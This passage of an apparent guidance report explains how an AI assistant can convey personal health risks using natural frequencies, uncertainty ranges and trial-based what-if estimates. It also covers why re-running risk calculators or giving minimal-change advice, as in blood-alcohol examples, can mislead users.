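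Risk calculators raise the same problem when someone turns their output into a label. Hemming and Taljaard calculated what happens when everyone with a risk of 20% or more is labelled "at risk" using QRISK2, the predecessor of the British heart calculator QRISK3. Of 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, about 90 have a heart attack or another cardiovascular event within ten years. The calculator labels 146 men "at risk", of whom 36 have an event and 110 don't. The other 54 men who have an event don't get the label. A user who reports that a clinic "flagged" him as high risk therefore belongs to a group in which about 25% have an event. If the clinic also gave him his own percentage, the assistant should use that, because it is more informative than the flag.

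### What to ask before answering

An assistant that replies to "my test was positive" with a number has guessed the baseline risk. It should first ask:

- Which test was it, and what did the report say? Sensitivity and false alarms differ between tests for the same disease, and "positive" on some reports only means that the lab wants a second sample.
- Why did you take it? Routine screening, symptoms, contact with an infected person and an affected relative can put the same user in different rows of the table.
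- What are your age and sex, and do you have any of the main risk factors for this disease? These settle the reference class, as they do for any other estimate.
- Have you had another test for the same thing? An earlier result has already changed the baseline.

The baseline should come from published rates for that group. A language model's own probabilities describe which word is likely to come next, and *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* argues that they can't stand in for the chance of disease before a test. The assistant should also leave the arithmetic to software. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, five recent models answered nearly all the multiple-choice questions correctly, but their errors were concentrated in questions that needed Bayes' theorem or covered science that is still changing.

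If the user says that the test was routine and that they have no symptoms, the reply might be:

> Of 1,000 people like you, 10 have this disease, and 9 of those 10 test positive. About 89 of the 990 people who don't have it also test positive. So of 98 people with a result like yours, 9 have the disease and 89 don't. A follow-up test can show which group you are in.

An assistant should not tell a user only that a positive result is "probably a false alarm", because they may then skip the follow-up, even though a 9 in 98 chance of disease is about nine times their risk before the test. If a user can't say why a doctor ordered the test, the assistant should give two answers, for example 9 in 98 if it was routine and 180 in 252 if 200 in 1,000 people with their symptoms have the disease.

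A follow-up test needs to be explained in the same way, with 9 in 98 as the new baseline. If it is a different test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 8 of the 9 ill people would test positive again, and so would about 8 of the 89 others. So 8 in 16 people with two positive results have the disease. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) suggests that natural frequencies may suit such sequences less well, and tests odds as an alternative. Each positive result multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 9 = 10, so 10 to 990 becomes 100 to 990 and then 1,000 to 990, or about even. Odds are convenient for the software, but counts still look like the better choice for the user, because they raised medical students' scores by about 30 percentage points even on the harder problems. Repeating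 the same test is less informative than this calculation implies if the cause of the false alarm, such as a harmless condition that the test also picks up, is still there.

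## Saying how uncertain the estimate is

People don't always believe a number about themselves. Trevena and colleagues cite studies in which patients and clinicians distrusted personalised risk estimates and sometimes disregarded them, and they advise developers to acknowledge any known limits in an estimate's accuracy. For an assistant, those limits have three sources:

| Source of doubt | What nobody knows for sure | How an assistant could put it |
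|---|---|---|
| Chance | Which people in the group will have a heart attack | "No one can tell whether you will be one of the 12" |
| The number | Whether the group's true rate is 12 in 100 | "The true figure is probably between 10 and 14 in 100" |
| The assistant | Whether it used the right calculator and the right facts | "This assumes your upper blood pressure is 148, as you typed" |

More research can reduce doubt about the risk estimate, but it can't remove chance. Bonner and colleagues call chance "first-order" uncertainty and doubt about the estimate "second-order" uncertainty, or ambiguity. They say people often have a limited understanding of both.

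### Chance

Most decision aids and online prognosis tools give a probability with little explanation of what it means for one person, according to reviews that Bonner and colleagues cite. The content analysis *Patient decision aids* describes one exception as good practice. It tells readers that when 2 in 100 people have a certain result, there is "no way to know if you will be one of the 2". The analysis didn't test this on readers, but the wording is short and works equally well in text and speech.

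Pictures are a less reliable way to convey chance. Trevena and colleagues report that scattering the shaded figures in an icon array can make people feel less sure about the risk, but scattered figures are harder to read, and animated versions haven't worked better than still ones.

### Doubt about the number

A calculator built on data from few patients can give an unreliable figure that looks as solid as any other. Riley, Collins and colleagues showed this in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025), using a formula for the chance of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. They built it once from 40,830 patients and once from 500. The version built from 500 gave one patient a risk of 24%, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 8% to 58%. That interval is roughly the range of estimates that other samples of the same size could have produced.

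Such an interval doesn't cover the possibility that the reference class is wrong for the user. When researchers checked a breast cancer model on new patients, those with an estimated 20% risk of recurrence had an actual risk of about 25% to 45%. Riley and colleagues say the cause could be chance or differences between these patients and those used to build the model. An assistant that knows of such a mismatch should describe it in words, for example "this calculator doesn't count your father's early heart attack, so your risk may be higher".

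A range is the most direct way to show uncertainty about a number, but its effect on worry is unclear. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes experiments in which people read that their risk of colon cancer was either 9% or between 5% and 13%. In text, the range made the risk seem larger and more worrying. Shown as a bar graph, the range had the opposite effect. A follow-up experiment found no difference between text alone and text with a picture. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* lists three studies in which a range and a single number led to the same perceived risk.

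The colon cancer experiments gave people a range instead of a single number, which may explain some of the worry. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions* cites work in which people took the upper limit of a range as the most reliable figure. A user who sees only "10 to 14 in 100" may therefore take 14 as their risk, so the assistant should give the best estimate first and the range after it. Adding the range probably won't make the answer harder to remember. In a breast cancer study included in *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, people recalled their risk equally well whether they were given a single number, a range or both.

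Ranges also lower trust less than vague words do. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. The text contained a number alone, a number with a range, or a number with a sentence saying that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The range lowered trust in the number by 0.17 standard deviations, which could be chance, and the sentence lowered it by a large 0.75. In a second experiment, doubling the width of the range didn't make the number seem more uncertain, so readers may not be able to tell a wide range from a narrow one without help.

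These were public statistics, not personal risks, and ranges have done worse in other studies. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe another in which either a drug company or a local doctor gave information about an acne drug's side effects. People found the source less credible when it gave a range, but credibility held up when the doctor gave a fairly narrow one. Nobody knows whether users treat an assistant more like the doctor or more like the drug company.

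Adding "estimated" or "around" to a number had no effect on trust in it, so it seems safe for an assistant to write "about 12 in 100".

### Describing the quality of the evidence

A range reflects imprecision, but a study can also be biased or too indirect to answer the question. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of explaining these limits to the public. It analysed responses from 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians to summaries of a real trial of whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. Some summaries had a plain-language caveat, some used the formal wording of GRADE, a system for rating evidence, and some had neither. Half of each group also saw a margin of error. The correct reading of the evidence was "mixed but more unsure than sure".

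| What the summary included | Correct, United States | Correct, Norway |
|---|---|---|
| No caveat | 21% | 43% |
| Plain-language caveat | 37% | 53% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% |
| Plain-language caveat and margin of error | 28% | 37% |

The plain caveat helped, although the Norwegian gain, taken alone, could be due to chance. Adding the margin of error removed much of the benefit, because more people then concluded that the evidence was "very unsure". About 73% of those who saw the margin of error also failed to work out that glasses might slightly reduce or slightly increase the risk. An assistant should therefore spell out what a range means instead of printing "12% ± 2".

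Showing the range in a picture doesn't seem to help much. Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021), in *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, showed 1,300 UK adults a fictional genetic test report with cancer risks such as "2 to 5 out of 8 women". Some people read only the text, while others also saw a picture that marked the uncertain icons with grey shading, a gradient or arrows. The three designs worked equally well. People who saw any picture remembered the size of the risk slightly better than those who read only the text.

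### Rounding and false precision

*Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes a 55-year-old woman who could be given a 10-year breast cancer risk estimate of 2.1% by one website and 5.05399% by another. The second estimate's five decimal places are worthless when the two estimates differ by almost 3 percentage points.

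Witteman and colleagues showed 3,422 US adults a hypothetical lifetime risk of kidney cancer of about 2%, written with zero to three decimal places. Between 7% and 10% more people found the whole number highly believable than the versions with decimals. Those who saw decimals had 30% to 39% lower odds of recalling the risk even roughly, as between 1% and 3%. The effect on believability was small, and most people who saw two versions side by side considered them equivalent. Rounding is still better because the decimals had almost no benefit.

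Turning 11.7% into "about 12 in 100" loses nothing that matters, but rounding causes trouble in three cases:

- **Small risks.** A risk of 0.4% would become "0 in 100", so the assistant should write "4 in 1,000".
- **Small differences.** If a drug lowers a risk from 2.4% to 1.6%, both figures round to 2 and the benefit disappears. "24 in 1,000 and 16 in 1,000" keeps it.
- **Risks close to a cut-off.** Rounding 9.6% to "10 in 100" could make the user think they have reached a 10% treatment threshold.

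In the last case, the decimal may not settle the matter either. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who wants a prostate biopsy only if his cancer risk is at least 5%. The standard formula gives 5.1%, but averaging over the uncertainty in the formula gives 4.7%. An assistant should tell him that his risk is too close to his cut-off for the calculator to determine whether it is above or below.

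### Doubt about the assistant

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared that line with fuller warnings in a preregistered experiment on 500 US adults. The generic line was the only warning for 116 of them. The other 384 first worked through a set of cards. Each card described one risk of AI models, gave an example of a faulty health answer and explained the fault. Some sets covered general AI risks and others health-specific risks. Half of the sets also explained why the faults arise, for example because models generate text by probability. Everyone then viewed the same five scripted health chats and rated their trust in AI for health information.

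Average trust on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.13 with the generic line and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 more than the general ones, even though both sets used health examples. Explaining the causes of the faults lowered trust by 0.21, though this could be due to chance.

The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Many participants wrote that they would check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

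With only the generic line, people who scored lowest on a two-question quiz about how AI works trusted AI the most and were the surest about when to use it. The cards reduced their trust the most, bringing it closer to that of higher scorers. Only people with higher scores became more confident after seeing the cards. Zhou and colleagues tested several traits this way without predicting the results, so the finding on trust (*p* = 0.033) is less secure than the one on confidence (*p* = 0.001).

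The experiment measured attitudes, so it can't show whether people became better at telling good answers from bad ones. Participants also had to rate every card, so they gave the cards far more attention than a warning in a real chat would get, and they saw the cards only once.

Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably estimate how often AI answers lead to harm, because people can ask about anything. That is fair for chatbots in general but less so for risk estimates, because researchers can measure how far an assistant's figures are from a calculator's, and the assistant can repeat the user's data so that the user can spot a wrong entry.

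### Whether admitting doubt puts people off

Some doctors and researchers object that admitting doubt gives people a reason to ignore a sound warning or put off a decision. Psychologists call part of this problem ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid options whose odds are unclear. Many people prefer a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. Similarly, a drug that prevents "about 3" heart attacks in 100 people may look better than one that prevents "between 1 and 5".

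The trials by Holst and colleagues partly support the objection. In Norway, three of the versions with a caveat reduced the share of people likely to wear or recommend glasses during a COVID-19 surge by 14 to 19 percentage points. In the United States, a caveat combined with a margin of error reduced it by about 21 points. The plain caveat also made the decision feel harder. But the evidence for glasses was weak, so it was reasonable for people to lose interest. These trials can't show that people would dismiss a well-supported warning.

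Other evidence suggests that people don't dismiss a risk just because it comes with a range. In the colon cancer experiments, a range in text made people more worried. Being open about uncertainty may also protect trust later. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which a COVID-19 vaccine turned out to work less well than people had first been told. Those who had heard about the uncertainty at the start lost less trust in the government's representative. The same may apply to an assistant, because a user's heart risk estimate will also change with new blood tests or an updated formula. However, nearly all of these studies used imagined situations, and few followed people over time.

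Patients differ in how much they want to know. Riley and colleagues quote a member of a patient group for a rare bone cancer, whose family had heard only that the patient had a "70% chance of survival". This person thought a range might have changed the treatment, but accepted that some families wouldn't want one, especially if only one treatment was available. Riley and colleagues want calculators to report uncertainty but don't think doctors should always pass it on to patients.

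A sensible default is for the assistant to mention chance every time and to add a range when the user asks for one or when it could change their choice. A range probably wouldn't change the 55-year-old's choice. If his true risk were 10 in 100, a drug that cuts it by 25% would prevent 2.5 heart attacks per 100 people, and if it were 14 in 100, the drug would prevent 3.5. The assistant can tell him that the benefit is about 3 in 100 either way. It should also avoid expressing uncertainty about only one side of a choice. If it gives the baseline risk as 12 in 100 without qualification but calls the drug's benefit uncertain, ambiguity aversion may push him towards doing nothing.

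If he does ask how sure the number is, the assistant could give the answer below. The range is invented for this example. When a calculator doesn't supply one, as most don't, the assistant should leave it out instead of guessing.

> Of 100 people of your age and sex with similar blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history, about 12 (probably between 10 and 14) will have a heart attack in the next 10 years. No one can tell whether you will be one of them. This figure comes from a standard heart-risk calculator and assumes that your upper blood pressure is 148, so it's worth checking that reading.

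## Answering what would happen if one factor changed

After hearing what a drug would do, the 55-year-old may ask, "What if I lost 10 kg?" The quickest way to answer is to run the risk calculator again with the new weight and report the difference, but that difference isn't the effect of losing 10 kg. It also depends heavily on the calculator. SCORE2 doesn't use weight, so his risk would stay at 12 in 100. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* (Krishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs of the American Heart Association's calculator, whose main equations don't use weight either. QRISK3 includes body mass index, a measure of weight for height, so it would give him a new figure.

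Some assistants already answer this way. Imrie and colleagues' system, which is connected to QRISK3, recalculated a patient's risk with a normal blood pressure, and they describe the result as showing the potential impact of the change. The system got all ten test questions of this kind right, but the test measured whether it ran the calculator correctly, and a correct calculation can still mislead the patient.

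### Why the difference between two predictions isn't the effect of a change

Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, built QRISK3 from the records of 7.89 million patients in England. They took each person's weight, blood pressure and smoking status at the start, then counted who later developed cardiovascular disease. The formula is therefore based on comparing heavier people with lighter people, not on tracking people who lost weight. It gives the same estimate for a man who has weighed 80 kg since he was 20 and an otherwise identical man who got down to 80 kg last month.

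People who differ in one input also differ in ways the calculator doesn't record. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PREDICT, a calculator based on the records of more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, takes a blood pressure drug and has an upper blood pressure of 120, PREDICT estimates a five-year cardiovascular risk of 11%. Changing the drug entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 8%. This is no reason to stop the drug, because doctors prescribe it to people who have had high blood pressure, and that history probably explains the higher risk.

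The inputs also affect one another. If an assistant lowers only the weight, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes stay the same, even though much of the benefit of losing weight probably comes from improving them. A similar problem made current smoking look protective in a model of COVID-19 deaths among more than 17 million UK adults, probably because the model also included respiratory diseases that smoking can cause. According to van Geloven and colleagues, misreading this result as a benefit of smoking almost led France to leave smokers out of its measures to protect vulnerable people.

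Other inputs partly reflect past exposure. QRISK3 has a category for former smokers, but those in its data had quit at different times, some probably many years earlier. Changing a smoker's entry to "former smoker" gives an estimate for an average former smoker, which may be lower than the risk of someone who has just quit.

Changing one factor in a risk calculator shows the effect of changing it in real life only under strict conditions. The other inputs must account for everything that influences both the factor and the disease, and none of them can be a consequence of the factor. The way people ended up in the data must also not distort the link between the factor and the disease. Researchers usually choose inputs because they improve the prediction, so a calculator would meet these conditions only by luck. More data or a more powerful model doesn't make up for failing to meet them.

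### The same change, calculated two ways

The size of the shortcut's error depends on the factor. In *Making predictions under interventions*, Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024) refitted PREDICT to data from 453,451 New Zealanders and changed one factor at a time for the patients it applied to. They then compared the ratio of new to old risk with the effects reported in published systematic reviews. A ratio of 0.75 means the risk falls by 25%.

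The table applies both sets of ratios to the 55-year-old's risk of 12 in 100, assuming he smokes and has high cholesterol and high blood pressure. The figures are only illustrative, because the ratios are averages for all cardiovascular events over five years. The decimals show the differences between the figures.

| Change | Ratio from re-running the calculator | His new risk | Ratio from published studies | His new risk |
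|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops smoking | 0.63 | 7.6 in 100 | 0.73 | 8.8 in 100 |
| Lowers his cholesterol without drugs | 0.73 | 8.8 in 100 | 0.75 | 9.0 in 100 |
| Starts a statin (drug and cholesterol entries changed) | 0.71 | 8.5 in 100 | 0.75 | 9.0 in 100 |
| Starts a statin (only the drug entry changed) | 0.97 | 11.6 in 100 | 0.75 | 9.0 in 100 |
| Starts a blood pressure drug (drug and pressure entries changed) | 1.12 | 13.4 in 100 | 0.73 | 8.8 in 100 |
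| Starts a blood pressure drug (only the drug entry changed) | 1.41 | 16.9 in 100 | 0.73 | 8.8 in 100 |

The two methods give nearly the same result for cholesterol but opposite results for the blood pressure drug. Lin and colleagues call a rise in risk from the drug implausible and attribute it to differences between patients that weren't in the data. They also analyzed the same records with a statistical method designed to estimate causes, and the result again showed the drug raising risk, with a ratio of 1.16.

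Entering a lower blood pressure reading and leaving the drug entry unchanged works much better. For an otherwise average man of 50, Krishnan and colleagues found that the PREVENT estimate rises from 2.3% at an upper pressure of 90 to 11.9% at 200. Spread evenly, that is a relative reduction of about 14% for every 10-point drop. *Update of the clinical guideline for hypertension diagnosis and treatment in Iran* cites trial evidence of 17–23% fewer major cardiovascular events for the same drop. If the 55-year-old's pressure fell from 148 to 138, his risk would be about 10 in 100 using either figure.

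An assistant can't tell from a calculator's output whether the shortcut works in a given case. It has to check the trials, and once it has the trial figure it doesn't need the shortcut. Some people do defend the shortcut, and Lin and colleagues cite work from more than 20 years ago in which calculators' answers were in line with trial results.

### How what-if answers change people's beliefs

A what-if answer might do little harm if people took it as a fact about the calculator. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether they do in two experiments with a total of 364 people. Participants imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary, and considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree, some are irrelevant, such as an office plant, and some are more likely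 to result from high pay, such as a penthouse.

The first experiment divided 93 people into three groups. The first group read only about the factors. The second also learned that an AI system had used them to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third saw the prediction and an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how well each factor went with a higher salary and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to earn more.

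People who saw the explanations recommended the factors more strongly than either of the other groups did. But they didn't rate the factors as better predictors of salary than the group that saw only the prediction did, so the explanations seem to have made people treat the factors as causes. The effect was small overall, and it wasn't significant for an advanced degree or the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already thought worth recommending.

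In the second experiment, half of the 271 participants also read a warning that AI systems learn correlations, so a factor linked to higher pay may not cause it. For people who saw explanations, the warning added that the explanations were also about correlations. The warning brought their recommendations down to the level of people who had seen only the prediction. The correction was incomplete because, in this experiment, the prediction alone had already made people somewhat keener to recommend the factors.

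The warning appeared on its own page and again before the questions, so a line below a chat reply would probably work less well. Tešić and Hahn also expect at least as large an effect on subjects less familiar than salary, which probably include heart disease. A user has a rough idea of whether an office plant raises pay, but may not know whether a given change in a blood test result would prevent a heart attack.

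### Filtering out implausible advice

The risk is greater when software chooses which factor to change. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes a hypothetical diabetes model that rates a young, overweight patient as high risk. An algorithm that searches for a change to improve the prediction might tell this patient to exercise less, which could happen if, for example, people in the data had taken up exercise after a doctor warned them about diabetes. In another example, the algorithm tells an 80-year-old with heart problems to take up intensive running.

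They propose three filters:

- The algorithm may change only factors that a person can act on.
- Hand-written rules reject suggestions that contradict medical knowledge, such as less exercise for an overweight patient with no other health problem.
- A second language model, given the patient's details, judges whether the remaining suggestions are practical.

One study built a heart-risk chatbot along these lines and tested it with 34 people. The study examined how people used, understood and trusted the advice and how much effort it took, so it can't show whether following the advice would lower anyone's risk.

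These filters are worth having, but they mainly catch advice that a doctor would immediately reject. They would keep an assistant from telling someone to stop taking a blood pressure drug. They would probably let through the 7.6 in 100 figure for stopping smoking, because quitting is good advice and only the size of the benefit is doubtful. They also don't help with advice meant only to move a prediction past a threshold, which has its own dangers.

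### Starting from trials instead

Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, distinguish explaining a prediction from recommending an action, which needs stronger assumptions. Someone who asks "what if I lost 10 kg?" is usually asking about an action. The assistant should therefore:

1. Find out what the user plans to do, since losing weight through diet, exercise or a drug may have different effects.
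2. Look for randomised trials of that action that counted the event the user asked about.
3. Apply the trial effect to the user's baseline risk, as with the heart drug.
4. Say which factors behind the estimate can't be changed.
5. Say how long the change takes to act.

Some calculators already have this what-if function. *Cardiovascular risk assessment tools in Asia* describes the Million Hearts tool, which updates a person's 10-year risk after aspirin, blood pressure or cholesterol treatment, or stopping smoking. Lin and colleagues used published effects from the same set as this tool.

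The second step can go wrong because some studies measure "risk" with a calculator. *Association between weight change and the predicted 10-year risk*, for example, relates weight change to the output of an American heart calculator, not to actual heart attacks. An assistant that cited such a study would still be taking the shortcut of relying on a calculator.

A treatment's effect can also vary with baseline risk. In the pooled statin trials described in *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention*, each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL cholesterol cut major cardiovascular events by 25% on average, but by 34% among people whose yearly risk was between 1% and 2%. The 55-year-old's risk is about 1.2% a year, so his 12 in 100 might fall to 8 instead of 9.

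If he asks about two changes at once, the assistant should multiply his risk by both ratios, not add the two benefits. A statin and a blood pressure drug together would lower his risk to 12 × 0.75 × 0.73, or about 7 in 100. This assumes the treatments don't strengthen or weaken each other, and Lin and colleagues cite a study that found no strong evidence that they do.

The baseline estimate from QRISK3 is the risk under usual care, because the patients in its data weren't taking statins at the start but some began later. The risk without any treatment is probably somewhat higher, so a low estimate doesn't prove that someone can safely go without treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a model predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Such patients had done well because hospitals treated them intensively, so sending new ones home based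 on that estimate could have been dangerous.

The fourth step keeps people from trying to lower their risk by changing the wrong inputs. Age, sex and family history are obvious examples, but QRISK3 also uses the level of deprivation where a person lives. Entering a wealthier postcode would lower the 55-year-old's estimate, but that doesn't mean moving there would lower their risk.

A calculator's risk figure falls as soon as someone types in a lower weight, but the person's actual risk takes longer to fall. The statin trials pooled in a major analysis lasted 4.8 years on average, according to *Brazilian guidelines on prevention of cardiovascular disease in patients with diabetes*, so even an estimate of 10-year benefit is partly extrapolated.

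For the 10 kg question, the assistant may find no suitable trial, since evidence on lifestyle changes is often lacking. It can then work through something that weight loss affects and that trials have studied. The Iranian guideline reports that lowering upper blood pressure by 5 points cuts major cardiovascular events by about 10%, based on 48 trials. Those were trials of drugs, as *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* explains, so the assistant must assume that a fall brought about by weight loss works as well. The reply might be:

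> I can't find a trial that shows how losing 10 kg changes the chance of a heart attack for someone like you. If losing the weight lowered your upper blood pressure by 5 points and you kept it there, your risk over 10 years might fall from about 12 in 100 to about 11 in 100. It could fall further if your cholesterol improved too. The benefit would build up over years. Part of your risk comes from your age, which you can't change.

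If the user still wants the calculator's figure, the assistant can present it as a comparison between people: "People like you who weigh 10 kg less have a risk of about 11 in 100." If QRISK3 returned 11, that sentence would be accurate, but "losing 10 kg would lower your risk to 11 in 100" would not be. Many users may take the comparison as a prediction about losing weight, so the assistant should add that the figure doesn't come from people who lost weight.

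## When advice to make the smallest sufficient change leads to unsafe action

Some people want to know how little they need to change. Suppose the 55-year-old has read that doctors offer a statin to anyone whose 10-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is 10 in 100 or more, and assume his 12 in 100 covers both events. He asks an assistant, "What's the least I'd have to do to get below 10?" The assistant could find the smallest change that gets him there and reply, "If you lower your upper blood pressure by 13 points, your risk falls below 10 in 100."

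Minimal-change advice tells people the smallest change that would have led to a different result. Researchers call it a counterfactual explanation because it describes a case that differs from the facts, and they developed it mainly to explain automated decisions. A bank that refuses a loan might write, "If you had asked for $2,000 less, you would have received the loan." The applicant learns what change would have been enough, and the bank keeps its formula private. Researchers have proposed more than 350 algorithms for producing such explanations, according to *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025). They have rarely tested these explanations on people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers in which only 21% included any test with users.

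A mistake about a loan application usually costs time or money. A mistake about driving or a drug dose can kill.

### Finding the smallest change

Suppose a model gives a person an unfavorable verdict based on their data. Of all the changes to the data that would make the verdict favorable, minimal-change advice picks the one with the lowest penalty, which is usually the distance between the new data and the old. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) shows that if larger changes always have larger penalties, the new data lie exactly on the boundary between the two verdicts. The advice therefore has no safety margin unless someone adds one.

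Take an 80 kg man who has had five drinks, each containing 14 g of alcohol, over two hours, and wants to know whether he can drive. The Widmark formula is the standard way to estimate a blood alcohol level. It divides the alcohol by body weight and by a factor of about 0.68 for men, then subtracts what the body has cleared, typically 0.015 percentage points an hour:

70 g ÷ (80,000 g × 0.68) = 0.129%

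0.129% − (2 × 0.015%) = 0.099%

That is above the limit of 0.08% in most of the United States. Four drinks would give 0.073%, so an app could explain, "If you'd had four drinks instead of five, you would have been under the limit." He can't undo the fifth drink, but he can wait. By the formula, his level would fall to the limit after another 75 minutes.

Some healthy people clear alcohol more slowly, at about 0.010 points an hour, and few people know their own rate. The table shows how much this matters.

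| Situation | Typical clearance | Slow but normal clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Five drinks, two hours after starting | 0.099% | 0.109% |
| One drink fewer | 0.073% | 0.083% |
| Five drinks, then a 75-minute wait | 0.080% | 0.096% |
| Two drinks fewer | 0.047% | 0.057% |

A man who clears alcohol slowly would be over the limit in both minimal-change cases. After the 75-minute wait, his level would be almost as high as the app had estimated before the wait. Two fewer drinks would have put him under the limit at either rate.

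Differences in drink size add more doubt. In an example from Warren and colleagues, an app explains that Sarah, who weighs 64 kg and has had four drinks in 90 minutes, would have been under the limit with three. A standard drink contains 10 g of alcohol in Ireland and 14 g in the United States, and the study recruited people from both countries. With the usual factor of 0.55 for women, the Widmark formula gives Sarah a blood alcohol level of about 0.06% after three Irish drinks and about 0.10% after three American ones.

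### Treating the line as a safe line

Legal limits reflect what the police can enforce and what the public will accept, as well as safety. Alcohol impairs driving well below 0.08%, and most European countries set the limit at 0.05% or lower. At 0.073%, the man could legally drive in Texas but not in France, though his driving would be equally impaired in both.

Clinical thresholds can lead to the same mistake. Doctors use a threshold of 10 in 100 to decide when to offer a statin. If the 55-year-old gets his risk down to 9.9 in 100, 99 of every 1,000 people like him will still have a heart attack or stroke within 10 years, compared with 101 at a risk of 10.1. If he concludes that he is now safe and turns down the statin, he gives up a risk reduction of about 2.5 in 100, almost the same as he would have had just above the threshold. This assumes that lowering his calculated risk lowers his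 real risk by the same amount, which often isn't true.

When a calculator uses categories, the smallest sufficient change can also have almost no health benefit. QRISK3 sorts current smokers into light (fewer than 10 cigarettes a day), moderate (10 to 19) and heavy (20 or more). A man who cuts down from 20 a day to 19 moves from heavy to moderate, which immediately lowers his estimated risk, although smoking one cigarette fewer makes almost no difference to his arteries.

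Even a large cut in smoking removes less danger than most people would expect. *Low cigarette consumption and risk of coronary heart disease and stroke* (Hackshaw, Morris and colleagues, 2018) pooled 141 cohort studies. Compared with men who had never smoked, men who smoked 20 cigarettes a day had 2.04 times the risk of heart disease, and men who smoked just one a day had 1.48 times the risk. If the risk for men who never smoked were 8 in 100, it would be about 12 in 100 for those who smoked one a day and about 16 in 100 for those who smoked 20. One cigarette a day carries nearly half the extra risk of 20. These figures compare different people, so they don't show exactly what happens to someone who cuts down, but a smoker who goes from 20 a day to one shouldn't assume that he has removed 95% of the danger.

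### What people do with the advice

In most experiments on minimal-change advice, people judge invented cases online. None of the experiments below recorded whether anyone drove after drinking or took a wrong dose.

Warren and colleagues tested 127 adults with SafeLimit, a simulated app that uses the Widmark formula to decide whether a person is over the limit. Participants first judged 40 invented drinkers and saw the app's verdict after each one. One group also saw an "if" explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a "because" explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only the verdict. Everyone then judged 40 new drinkers without feedback.

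| Group | Correct judgments | Trust in the app (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|
| "If" explanation | 64% | 26.2 |
| "Because" explanation | 61% | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59% | 23.1 |

Guessing would get about 50% right. The "if" group did better than the control group, but its lead over the "because" group could be due to chance. The difference in trust between those two groups was much larger, so the "if" wording made people trust the app more than the "because" wording did, without clearly teaching them more about it.

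With practice, participants got better at accounting for sex and for whether the person's stomach was full, which have only two values each, but not for the most relevant factors, which were the number of drinks, body weight and time spent drinking. Someone who reads "three drinks instead of four" may remember the number three and apply it on another evening, when it no longer holds.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, also used SafeLimit to study people's own choices. Across four experiments, 720 adults each rated an app's explanations for 16 cases and then judged 16 new cases without its help. About half saw SafeLimit. The rest saw ChemSafe, an invented app that applied the same numbers to chemical safety under unfamiliar labels such as "PNEC rating". The explanations said "fewer units" or "more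 units" without giving the smallest sufficient number.

In the first experiment, people found "if" explanations (a drinker would have passed "if he had drunk on a full stomach") more helpful than "because" explanations (he failed "because he drank on an empty stomach"), but the "if" explanations did not help them predict the app's verdicts any better. In the second, 173 people imagined that each case described them and chose whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. Overall, the choices of people who had seen "if" explanations matched the app's verdicts more often. But in the cases that the app would call over the limit or unsafe, people who had seen "because" explanations did better, by about 8 percentage points (uncertainty range 1 to 15).

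Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation works best when it mentions the bad outcome, but their results can also be described more simply. Participants had only two options, so when the "if" group was 8 points less accurate on the unsafe cases, it was choosing to go ahead 8 points more often. It was about 15 points more accurate on the safe cases, so it went ahead more often there too. The "if" explanations seem to have made people more willing to drive or handle the chemical, whether or not the app would have judged it safe.

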